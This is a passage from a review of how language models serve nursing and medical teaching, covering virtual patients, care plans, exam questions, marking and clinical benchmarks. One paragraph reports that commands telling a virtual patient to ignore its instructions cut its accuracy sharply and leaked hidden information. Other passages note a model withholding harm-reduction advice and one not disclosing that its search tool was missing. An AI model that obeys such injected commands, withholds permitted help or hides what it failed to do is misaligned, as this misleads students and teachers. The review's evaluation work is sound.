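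In the study, speech recognition was another source of error, one that written tests miss. The program the team chose for its speed got about a quarter of the words wrong on a standard set of recordings. If it gets a student's question wrong, the virtual patient can give an answer that is faithful to its part but doesn't address what the student asked.

### Emotional range and variety

Studies disagree about whether virtual patients show too little emotion or too much. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a doctor gives bad news to a patient with advanced cancer. Ordinary virtual patients reacted with restraint. The researchers then added a second AI component that decides, before each reply, how strong the patient's emotion should be and how composed the patient stays. With GPT-4o mini, the average score rose from 2.45 to 3.70 out of 5 for shock and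 from 2.00 to 3.52 for emotional breakdown.

These scores came from another model, GPT-5 mini, and they measure how strongly an emotion appears. A virtual patient that showed intense distress in every conversation would score very well, although some real patients take bad news quietly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that palliative care clinicians still need to assess the system.

In the ten-model comparison, by contrast, virtual patients expressed more fear, sadness and disgust than the doctors who played patients. About 69% of the doctors' replies were emotionally neutral, compared with about 51% of the models' replies. The setting probably explains much of the disagreement, since these were routine interviews about respiratory symptoms. The emotion-labelling software may also have misclassified descriptions of phlegm as disgust.

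Developers can assign moods directly. In *Toward Scalable Patient Safety Training* (2025), Hu, Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o to play five members of an intensive care team after a patient's death. A nurse had given the patient a wristband that meant "do not resuscitate", thinking it signalled an allergy. Trainees interview the staff, who may be defensive, confused or frustrated. Hu and colleagues report only an informal review, so it is unknown whether the facts a character gives stay the same when its mood changes.

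A lack of variety in symptoms is harder to notice than a lack of emotion, because each patient can seem believable on its own. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by having them complete questionnaires as psychiatric patients and comparing their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. On a depression questionnaire, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. When the models were told to portray mild depression, their typical total was 12, which is in the moderate range.

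Students who practise only with such patients will rarely meet someone who is depressed but sleeps well. They could hear "yes" to every symptom they ask about and never learn how to interpret a "no". Giving the models real people's symptom profiles restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews. A teacher can apply the same idea by listing the symptoms a patient doesn't have.

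Virtual patients also exaggerated their symptoms in *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), where expert raters tended to score the symptoms as more severe than the developers had specified. A student learning to use a rating scale may therefore score the conversation correctly but appear to be wrong.

### Protections during live use

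The first protection is to restrict what the model can draw on. *DIPSY* (2026) writes each reply in two stages so that the patient reveals only information relevant to the question. If the profile contains nothing relevant, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies having the symptom. But denying a symptom that the profile doesn't mention can also be an invention. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a missing fact as unknown, even when the interviewer assumes it. For example, if a student asks about "the tablets you mentioned" and the patient never mentioned any, the question doesn't add tablets to the patient's record. The conversation can still change how open or hesitant the patient is.

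Restricting a virtual patient's source material doesn't remove all errors. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* describes a virtual patient that draws its answers from a database built on de-identified hospital records. It answered 94.15% of questions about the records correctly.

A second protection is to check each reply automatically before the student sees it. Zhang and colleagues' system compares a draft reply with the patient's profile and can have the model rewrite it. In 25-turn interviews, the system scored higher overall for preserving the facts than four other designs. One AI judge rated it 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the next best design, and another rated it 3.11, compared with 2.50. The two judges' ratings of the system differed by more than its lead over the next best design, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

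Checking replies also takes time, and students notice the delay. Some systems already used in teaching skip this step. *Knowledge Acquisition, Case Discussion, and Engagement in Health Professional Students* used a fixed medical record and told the model to stay within the case, but did not check each reply automatically.

Virtual patients also need protection against users who tell the model to ignore its instructions. When Harada added such commands to the questions, the patient's accuracy fell from 0.947 to 0.098. A simple filter that removed the commands restored it to 0.945, but the patient still disclosed forbidden information as often as before. Filters can also block legitimate questions. In Hong Kong, Microsoft's safety filter sometimes rejected the Cantonese for "Why do you come to see a doctor?", a routine triage question. Schools should therefore test these systems with ordinary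 clinical questions in the language their students will use.

No automatic check catches everything, so the software should log each conversation, along with the script and model version. Teachers can then read a sample, as *Digital Standardized Patients* recommends doing after a system is introduced. The sample has to be fairly large. If 3% of replies are wrong, a teacher who reads 20 replies has less than an even chance of seeing an error.

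Teachers can find contradictions faster by testing for them. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a method that rewords and repeats questions from four points in a conversation. Evaluators then compare both answers to each question with each other and with the record. A teacher could do this by hand for the most important facts in a case, such as allergies, medicines and when symptoms began. For high-stakes assessments, *Digital Standardized Patients* recommends keeping a person involved throughout.

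Students should also have an easy way to report a strange reply, ideally a button that saves the conversation at that point. In the Hong Kong project, student feedback helped reveal inconsistent answers, passive patients and replies that looked like computer code, but the team found the invented clinical facts and the leaks of hidden information in its own testing. Students don't know the script, so they can't report a false symptom that sounds plausible. After the session, schools could give students the approved facts to compare with their notes, which would expose some of these errors before the debriefing ends.

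## How accurate are generated care plans, exam questions and feedback?

A wrong care plan teaches students wrong care, a wrong answer key takes marks from students who answered correctly, and wrong feedback can persuade a student to give up a correct idea. Experts rate generated care plans fairly well. The best recent models usually mark the correct answer in the exam questions they write, but many of those questions still need rewriting. Automated marking works better for scoring checklists than for assessing communication.

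### Care plans

A nursing diagnosis names the patient's response to an illness, such as a risk of falling, rather than the illness itself. Many schools have students choose diagnoses from a standard list published by the association NANDA International.

*Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)* (Abudari, Abu-abbas and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating form for care plans built around the five steps of the nursing process: assessment, diagnosis, planning, implementation and evaluation. Its 34 items include whether the plan separates what the patient reports from what the nurse observes, whether the goals are measurable and have a deadline, and whether the interventions are safe and evidence-based. Raters score each item from 1 (very poor or absent) to 4 (excellent), taking into account accuracy, clinical relevance, completeness and clarity.

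In mid-2025, the researchers gave eight AI systems the same prompt and the same eight fictional patients, two each from medical-surgical, children's, maternity and mental health nursing. Twenty-three Jordanian nursing experts rated the 64 care plans without knowing which system had written them. Five to eight experts scored each plan.

| System | Average score (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| PopAI, paid | 3.44 |
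| ChatGPT, paid | 3.37 |
| DeepSeek | 3.27 |
| Gemini, paid | 3.26 |
| Gemini, free | 3.23 |
| PopAI, free | 3.18 |
| ChatGPT, free | 3.14 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2.99 |

The overall difference between the systems could be due to chance (p = 0.14), although the paid version of PopAI did clearly better than Copilot in a direct comparison. Abudari and colleagues conclude that paid versions consistently outperformed free ones. But Gemini's paid and free versions were only 0.03 points apart, and DeepSeek, which was free, did as well as paid Gemini.

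The average scores for the five parts of the plans were close, at 3.18 for planning, 3.20 for evaluation, 3.21 for diagnosis, 3.26 for assessment and 3.29 for implementation, so they give little reason to single out planning as the weakest. A small comparison in *The Integration of AI into the Nursing Process* suggests that models perform worse on the steps after diagnosis. ChatGPT chose the same diagnosis as an expert panel in two of three cases, but in one of those two it chose a different goal and intervention. It agreed least with the panel in the third case.

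The NPET scores can't show how many plans contained a dangerous error. The safety of the interventions is only part of one of the 34 items, so a plan that scored 1 on that item and 4 on the rest would still average 3.91. The study also didn't compare the plans with any written by nurses or students. Abudari and colleagues recommend the form to educators, but a teacher who uses it as the only rater should be cautious, because individual raters agreed only moderately about the quality of the diagnoses (an intraclass correlation of 0.49).

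In *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of diagnoses more directly. In March 2025, they gave language models cases of inflammatory bowel disease and compared the models' nursing diagnoses with an expert panel's. The models did better with the NANDA list in the prompt than with internet access alone. Even with the list, Gemini's F1 score was only 0.59, which the paper calls adequate. The F1 score combines the share of the model's diagnoses that the panel also chose with the share of the panel's diagnoses that the model found. If both listed ten diagnoses and six matched, the score would be 0.6.

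On average, Gemini also ranked diagnoses four places away from where the panel ranked them. A student following a plan with the right diagnoses in the wrong order could teach a patient about diet before dealing with dehydration. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two good nurses can describe the same patient's problems differently.

The most recent evidence comes from a maternity service in Xi'an, China. *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared care plans that ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 wrote for 120 women who had recently given birth. The models were tested in May and June 2026, using de-identified summaries of the women's records. Three clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each plan, rated ChatGPT's plans higher for clinical appropriateness, completeness, safety and advice on when to call a doctor, but rated DeepSeek's higher for tailoring to the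 individual patient.

On general questions about postpartum guidelines, however, DeepSeek had scored higher for safety and completeness. A school therefore can't assume that a model that answers guideline questions more safely will also write safer care plans. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the plans only as first drafts for clinicians to review. They did not classify errors, so the study gives no error rate for these newer models.

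### Exam questions straight from the model

A multiple-choice question has one correct option, called the key, and several wrong ones, called distractors. A good distractor looks plausible to students who haven't learned the material but clearly wrong to those who have.

*Can AI Write MCQs?* (August 2026) compared 25 graduate nursing questions generated by GPT-4 with 25 written by humans. The 27 nurse educators who rated them could not tell GPT-4's questions from their colleagues' and scored GPT-4's slightly higher, at 32.7 against 31.6 out of 40. But the generated questions had gone through repeated prompting and expert refinement, while each human question had been checked only once, by its own writer. No students answered the questions. The result shows that experts can turn generated drafts into questions that other experts like, but it does not show how good the drafts were.

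*Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested unedited questions from seven recent models. Each model wrote one question for each of 60 assignments, without web search. Two clinicians reviewed the results without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers counted an answer key as wrong if it conflicted with the evidence, the model's explanation didn't support it, or another option was equally defensible.

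| Model | Correct keys (of 60) | Ready to use | Minor revision | Major revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-5 | 59 | 0 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57 | 2 | 26 | 32 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57 | 0 | 13 | 47 |
| Gemini-3.5 | 54 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8 | 44 | 0 | 18 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| Doubao-2.1 | 37 | 0 | 13 | 47 |

Across all seven models, 69 of 420 answer keys (16%) were wrong. The best models made far fewer mistakes, but even GPT-5.6's 5% error rate is serious in a test. If that rate held for other topics, an unchecked 20-question quiz would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong key. Checking the format does not reveal these errors. Every question from Qwen3.8 had the required structure at the first attempt, yet more than a quarter of its keys were wrong.

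Every model wrote weak distractors, with median ratings of only 2 or 3 out of 5. This helps to explain why the clinicians considered just two questions ready to use. Their standard was also strict, since only a top rating counted as ready, and the models could revise only the format of their questions.

Other reviewers have given higher ratings. In *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation* (July 2026), five models, including ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, received high ratings for overall usability. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that different cases, thresholds and rater training may explain the contrast with their own results. In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions*, experts checked 100 unedited anatomy questions from a chatbot. They accepted 33 unchanged,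 wanted minor edits to 18 and rejected 17, mostly for factual errors. They dropped the other 32 because these didn't fit the course or had a structure the experts disliked.

People also write flawed exam questions. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* compared GPT-4o's questions with human ones for an emergency medicine examination. Reviewers found factual errors in 6% of the generated questions and 4% of the human ones, and writing flaws in 37% and 35%. The difference was larger for difficulty, which was unsuitable in 14% of the generated questions and 1% of the human ones. GPT-4o's questions also tested recall more often and the application of knowledge less often.

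Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026) pooled older studies in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* and found GPT-4's questions similar to human-written ones in relevance, clarity and distractor quality, but they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Their search ended in November 2024, and none of the 15 included studies concerned nursing.

### Edited questions in real exams

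Reviewers can only estimate an exam question's difficulty (the share of students who answer it correctly) and its discrimination (how well it separates stronger from weaker students). Teachers can measure both after students have taken the exam.

*AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) followed questions from the first draft to a Swiss national examination in gynaecology and obstetrics. GPT-4o had to produce 90 drafts to yield 45 good enough for the review board. Most of the rejected drafts were too simple (27) or had structural flaws, such as implausible distractors or clues to the answer (24). Twelve had factual errors, irrelevant content or unclear patient descriptions, and some drafts had more than one fault.

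The board, which didn't know who had written each question, approved 23 of the 45 generated questions and 15 of the 23 expert-written questions it received. Including drafts that never reached the board, about a quarter of the generated drafts were approved, compared with 60% of the experts' 25 drafts.

The exam committee allowed only 12 generated questions into the examination and preferred the best ones. The 304 candidates still found them easier, answering 84.7% correctly, compared with 73.5% for new expert questions and 69.4% for questions from earlier exams. The generated questions separated stronger and weaker candidates about as well as the others, but more of them had no working distractor (a wrong option chosen by at least 5% of candidates). Weak distractors probably made the questions easier, because candidates could rule out the wrong options without knowing the right one.

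Results from other exams vary:

- In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students took a test with both kinds of question. Average discrimination was 0.19 for generated questions and 0.29 for human ones, and 56% of the generated questions fell below the accepted minimum of 0.20, compared with 26% of the human ones. On three generated questions, weaker students did better than stronger ones, which can be a sign of a wrong key or a misleading question.
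- In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (August 2026), editing brought difficulty to a similar level, but discrimination was half that of the teachers' questions (0.09 against 0.18).
- In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (August 2026), the generated questions were much easier, with no significant difference in discrimination.
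- In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (February 2026), a custom GPT trained on lecture slides and old exam questions matched the teachers on both measures. Neither set discriminated well, and the researchers had already removed one bad human question from the comparison.

Expert editing can evidently remove factual errors but still leave a question too easy. Exam statistics can't replace that editing. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* analysed six years of ordinary exams and found that only 0.6% of questions needed correction, usually because the answer key was wrong or more than one answer was correct. The most consistent warning sign was that few students answered correctly, but the statistical thresholds still missed a notable share of the flawed questions. Practice quizzes rarely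 get this much analysis, so a wrong answer key in one can mislead students for years.

### Written feedback

Feedback can fail even when the model has good reference material. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, Stephenson, Morrigan and colleagues (2026) built a custom chatbot for trainee physician associates in Britain. It ran mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with a marking guide and official product information for 100 common drugs. Between March and October 2025, it wrote feedback on 20 students' answers to short pharmacology quizzes, and a teacher checked every file before release.

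Eight of the 20 files needed correction, and four of those had major errors. Most of these left out important side effects or contraindications (reasons not to give a drug). One named the wrong ingredients for a combination inhaler. The chatbot sometimes accepted a student's false assumption and based its advice on it. For example, if a student explains why a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, feedback that only improves the explanation will reinforce the mistake.

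Using the chatbot saved time even with checking. It took about 11 minutes to generate feedback for all 20 students, and the teacher spent 56 minutes reviewing and correcting it, compared with an estimated 2.8 hours to write the feedback by hand. The error count includes only the errors that one teacher noticed, so the true number may be higher.

In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, experts checked a chatbot's comments on 1,108 exchanges between mental health professionals and simulated patients and found 79% of the comments completely correct. The chatbot identified a technique that the participant had not used in 7.3% of exchanges and missed one that the participant had used in 6.3%. It was especially likely to miss empathy, overlooking it in 30 of 79 cases. A student who gets no credit for responding kindly to a frightened patient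 may conclude that the response was wrong. Participants had a better opinion of the chatbot than these figures justify, describing its feedback as accurate in 84% of their survey responses.

### Marks and examination scores

Models mark most reliably when they have to find specific facts in a text. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (September 2026), ChatGPT and Gemini checked transcripts for 55 elements of a patient's history. Each agreed closely with a human reviewer (kappa 0.89).

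Short written answers are somewhat harder to mark, and the choice of model matters a lot. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) compared models with three human markers on 902 answers from French medical students. The table gives weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement. It omits GPT-4.5, the only model that did not mark the answers twice.

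| Marker | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Human markers with one another | 0.90–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the human majority | 0.88–0.90 |
| GPT-4o3 with the human majority | 0.82–0.89 |
| GPT-5 with the human majority | 0.77–0.79 |
| Mistral Pro with the human majority | 0.56–0.63 |
| GPT-4o with the human majority | 0.29–0.31 |

These were the July and September 2025 versions. Four of the five questions on which the human markers agreed least were also among the worst for the two best models. An unclear marking guide could cause both problems. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, agreement between GPT-4 and an expert on one question rose from 0.65 to 0.94 after the researchers refined the guide.

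AI and teachers agree less when scoring communication. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, had DeepSeek-V3 and teachers score 92 Chinese medical students who interviewed a virtual patient. The intraclass correlation was 0.54 for gathering information but only 0.29 for communication. Total scores out of 100 differed by about three points on average, with an expected range from five points in the student's favour to more than seven against. Teachers gave half the students between 91 and 95 points, so such a difference could greatly change a student's rank.

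The model probably gave weaker students lower scores than the teachers did, although the paper says it was relatively generous to them. The model's scores ranged from 77 to 100 and the teachers' from 84 to 99, and the teachers' scores exceeded the model's by more when scores were lower. Some of the disagreement also came from the teachers, who had no formal training in using the scale together. Differences in their strictness accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in communication scores.

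One model may mark too low and another too high. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro mark 40 transcripts of Japanese interview training in January 2026. Two educators gave an average of 5.18 out of 6, compared with 4.09 from Gemini and 3.68 from GPT-5.2. This gap is large because, in several categories, a 5 meant that a doctor could work without direct supervision and a 4 meant that the doctor still needed it. The intraclass correlations with the educators were only 0.22 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.2. In the group's earlier study, GPT-4 had instead overrated physical examination and clinical reasoning.

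The models in the Japanese study might have marked less harshly if they had been given sample transcripts with approved scores. Human examiners are also an imperfect standard. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, an AI examiner agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (average kappa 0.39 versus 0.33). But the AI examiner was marking another AI that played the doctor, and it did poorly on cases that called for strict marking.

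High correlations between AI and teacher scores for reflective writing can be misleading. *Beyond Red Pen* reports a correlation of 0.990 between ChatGPT's and teachers' total scores for dermatology students' reflections. The correlations for the two parts of the score were only 0.678 for clinical reasoning and 0.734 for the structure of the reflection. Such a high correlation for the total is hard to reconcile with these figures unless errors in the two parts almost cancelled out. ChatGPT also gave slightly higher marks for clinical reasoning than teachers did, possibly because it rewarded answers that followed the marking guide's structure.

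### Which decisions to leave to a teacher

A teacher should approve every answer key before students see the test. The safest way is to answer each question before looking at the model's key, and to rewrite any question that has a second defensible answer. For a care plan, someone with clinical experience should decide which problem comes first and whether each intervention is safe for that patient. A qualified person should also check feedback on medicines, because a missing warning is hard for a student to notice.

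A model can mark checklist items in practice sessions, where an error does limited harm and a teacher can correct it. People should still decide who passes or fails, especially for communication and clinical reasoning. Gao and colleagues consider their system suitable for practice and for gathering extra evidence about a student, but not for making high-stakes decisions on its own.

Schools that use automated marking can first test it on old student work that several teachers have marked separately. The teachers should check whether the automated marks tend to be too high or too low, as well as how closely they match the teachers' marks on average, and check the weakest students' scores one by one. They need to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because an adjustment that lowers marks to correct the old model would make the errors worse if the new model already marks too low.

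## How far can the models' own clinical knowledge be trusted today?

The models of late 2026 have far more medical knowledge than those in most teaching studies. They do very well on examination questions, but on real consultation cases even the best sometimes give advice that could seriously harm a patient, usually because they leave out a necessary step. Few recent tests cover nursing, and most measure how a model answers questions, which is only part of what writing a case requires.

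### Nursing licensing questions

Most published scores on nursing licensing questions come from older models such as GPT-4. *NurseLLM* (October 2025) presents a small model trained for nursing. The model answered more than 76% of one set of such questions correctly, while medical models such as Med42 and OpenBioLLM scored below 70%.

GPT-4o wrote a second set of questions for the same study. NurseLLM scored over 91% on this set and GPT-4o mini scored 94.97%, but GPT-4o did not answer all of its own questions correctly. The paper attributes this to randomness in the model's output. Some of the answer keys may also have been wrong, as in the epilepsy questions that newer models wrote. A high score on questions written by a model partly measures agreement with that model.

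Newer models would probably score close to the maximum on nursing questions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) notes that language models now score too high on traditional tests of medical knowledge for those tests to separate good models from better ones.

### Open-ended health questions

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, uses realistic conversations about health instead of multiple-choice questions. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, and an AI model normally does the marking. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers the questions that clinicians ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from September 2026, gives these scores out of 100:

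| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

GPT-6 Astra scores 95.5 on one version of HealthBench and 36.6 on another, so a score is hard to interpret unless the version is named. The scores also do not measure the share of answers that are safe. OpenAI considers the original HealthBench close to its noise ceiling, where differences between the best models mean little, and recommends the Professional version.

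Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. GPT-6 Astra's answers on the Professional version averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI wrote and ran the test, and it also sells the model. On September 22, it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores because of a configuration error.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) also compared GPT-5.5 Instant, a free model released in May 2026, with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel rated the model's answers to health questions above the physicians' answers. This matters for students, many of whom use free versions.

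In the same article, OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It does not publish the starting rate, so students could still see frequent errors (if the rate fell from 10% to 2.9%, for example) or only rare ones (if it fell from 1% to 0.29%).

Independent comparisons tend to be small and slow to appear. In *Large language models in sports injury care* (Kaya, Huri and colleagues, 2026), five orthopaedic specialists rated answers to 15 cases. GPT-5's median rating was 4.60 out of 5 and GPT-4o's was 4.00, but the typical difference on the same case was only 0.20 points. Newer models have since replaced both.

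### Harmful advice and missing steps

The NOHARM benchmark measures safety more directly. Wu and colleagues started with 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, specialists rated possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic at a stated dose, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers could then count both harmful recommendations and necessary actions that a system left out. They tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, mostly in May and June 2026.

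Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Some of the systems were from earlier generations, so the higher figure does not describe the best current models. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system avoided only about a third of that risk and the best more than nine-tenths. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

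Even the lowest rate is too high for unchecked teaching material. If a system with a 2.9% error rate wrote treatment plans for 20 similar cases, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one contained a potentially severe error. The rate for ordinary nursing cases could well be lower, since doctors usually ask specialists about patients they find difficult.

Omissions also depend on the topic. *IatroBench* (April 2026) scores the harm from missing information from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 in ten "Golden Hour" scenarios (emergencies in which minutes count) and 1.8 in nine scenarios on harm reduction (making risky behaviour such as drug use safer). A Claude Opus model scored 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. These figures are rough because most rest on one answer per scenario. GPT-5.2's gap may be due to safety training that made it withhold advice on sensitive subjects. A teacher who uses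 a model to write a case about opioid use should therefore check for missing advice as well as wrong advice.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests 20 models on 900 cases and includes GPT-6 Astra, so the results date from September 2026 or later. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, but its lead over the next four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 (71.1) and GPT-6 Astra (68.8), was too small to establish a ranking. The older Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, lower than a policy of sending every patient for urgent care would score.

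Any such benchmark score can be misleading if the answer key is wrong. When Cortico reviewed its earlier answer key, the key disagreed with the reference on 37 of 142 cases (26%). Cortico then replaced the key with rules that each cite a source, and tested them on new cases.

### Why a high score does not settle the matter

An examination question supplies the relevant facts and has a fixed answer, whereas the writer of a case has to invent the facts and keep them consistent. Suppose a man with heart failure gains two kilograms overnight and is given a diuretic. His fluid chart, weight, blood pressure and potassium all have to change at believable speeds over the next two stages of the case. A model may answer questions about each of these correctly and still write a case in which his fluid balance is normal on the night he gained the weight.

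Solving a case is also a different task from writing one. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that leading models can match or outperform clinicians on some reasoning tasks, but mostly in studies with simulated patients and well-organised case histories. A teacher who asks a model to write a case has no such history to give it.

The closest recent test of consistency, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, measures how well models combine information from long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at 41.7%. These records are much longer than a teaching case, so models should do better on a few pages. Even so, the results are a reason for teachers to be careful when they ask a model to write a case from a thick patient file.

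Models can also change their advice when irrelevant details change. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,000 variants of their cases without altering the right treatment, and every model did worse on the variants than on the originals. Kaya and colleagues used a milder test, asking the same question about each case three times. The answers agreed in 14 of 15 cases, but in the other case one of GPT-4o's answers recommended a different treatment.

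Separate scores for each ability are more informative for a school than a combined score, which can hide the ability a teacher cares about. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58, but medical knowledge accounts for only a quarter of the index and avoiding hallucinations for a tenth. General office work and the use of software tools make up 40%.

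The model that answers a question may not be the one that earned the published score. Artificial Analysis labels its Claude results "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model can take over some requests. According to R&D World, the biology safeguards in Claude Fable 5.1 trigger 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions than those introduced with Fable 5, though Anthropic gives no absolute rate. Questions about infections or poisons seem most likely to be affected.

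### Drug doses and calculations

Wrong doses appeared in the earliest ChatGPT scenarios, but benchmarks for newer models seldom give a separate error rate for dosing. The Healthcare & Medical Index lists calculating a child's dose among the tasks it represents, but none of its six component tests is specifically about dose calculation.

A dose can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, because the same drug is sold in different concentrations. Suppose a child in a case weighs 14 kg and is prescribed 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, or 210 mg. A common British suspension contains 120 mg in 5 ml, so the nurse should give 8.75 ml. A common American one contains 160 mg in 5 ml, so the right volume is about 6.6 ml. If the case states the British volume but the ward stocks the American suspension, the child receives 280 mg, a third too much.

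The teacher should therefore supply the weight, the concentration and the local dose limit, and ask the model to show each step. A second person can then repeat the calculation without looking at the answer. Someone still has to look up the dose in a drug reference, because a correct calculation based on the wrong dose per kilogram gives the wrong volume.

### Invented references

*Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy*, a 2024 review, describes how an early version of ChatGPT invented article titles and identification numbers for PubMed, the main database of medical research, to support its answers. Models that search the web can now find real articles, but users can't always tell whether a model has searched.

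OpenAI tests this by giving a model a task that normally needs a search when the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An answer written without a search may contain references from the model's training, and some of them may not exist.

A real reference can also fail to support the claim, like the negative trial reported as favourable in the Cairo sessions. A teacher has to open each article and find the sentence that supports the case. If the article gives a dose, it is also worth checking which patients received it.

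Some invented content is more dangerous than other invented content. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things. They therefore sorted the errors of five models by severity instead of only counting them. A school that logs corrections could also sort them by severity, so that ten misquoted page numbers don't look worse than one wrong insulin dose.

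### Outdated and foreign guidelines

After a guideline changes, many web pages may still give the old advice. Web search helps only if the model retrieves the new version and identifies it as the one that applies.

The right clinical answer can depend on the country as well as the date. In June 2026, OpenAI's physicians compared answers and checked, among other faults, for failure to adapt to local healthcare. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers had this fault less often than those from older models or those written by physicians. The result is encouraging for national differences, such as emergency phone numbers, but a model can't apply a hospital's internal protocol unless someone supplies it.

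High benchmark scores may not predict how well a model performs in another country. The NOHARM cases all come from one academic medical centre, and advice its specialists would approve could break the rules of an Irish ward.

### Medical images

The evidence on how well models read medical images is discouraging. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) took part in a *Nature Medicine* study that tested models including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on medical reasoning with images. He wrote in June that the models were not ready, citing faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and hallucinations. The three models named here have successors that may do better.

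A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, if a student uploads a photograph of a heel and writes that the patient has been in bed for weeks, the model could guess a pressure injury from the words alone. A teacher can test for this by keeping the text and replacing the photograph with one of healthy skin. If the answer stays the same, the model is not using the image properly.

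Generated images can contain errors too, so a real image with a confirmed diagnosis and permission for use is safer for teaching than a generated image or a model's interpretation of an image.

### False details in the prompt

A language model may build on a mistake in a question when it should point it out. For example, a teacher may mistype a potassium result, or a student may ask about a test that doesn't exist. Omar and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine* by planting one fabricated detail in each patient vignette. They concluded that language models were highly vulnerable to such details.

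The models in that study are now old. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review from May 2026, also classifies the study's test as unlike real practice because the false details were intentional. This distinction matters less for a teacher, because an accidental error in a prompt can have the same effect as a planted one. The review classifies another study as realistic. That study tested whether models conform to misleading opinions in psychiatric assessment.

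Allaf and Ozcan asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, so any detailed answer to those 45 had to be invented. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026) took published cases, added a clinician's harmful suggestion for the next step, and tested whether models repeated it. As the title indicates, a harmful suggestion from a clinician can make a model's answer worse, and a sound one can improve it.

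This is a particular problem for students, who tend to include their own theory when they ask for help. If a student writes "I think she is anxious, so how do I calm her down?" about a breathless patient, the model may explain relaxation techniques and never mention oxygen levels. Asking "What could explain this, and what should I measure first?" gives the model less to agree with.

Schools can test their own system in an afternoon. A teacher could write ten questions about invented drugs or scales and ten about real but uncommon ones, then count how often the model accepts the invented ones and rejects the real ones. The real ones are needed because a model that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

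### How much do search, better prompts and second checks help?

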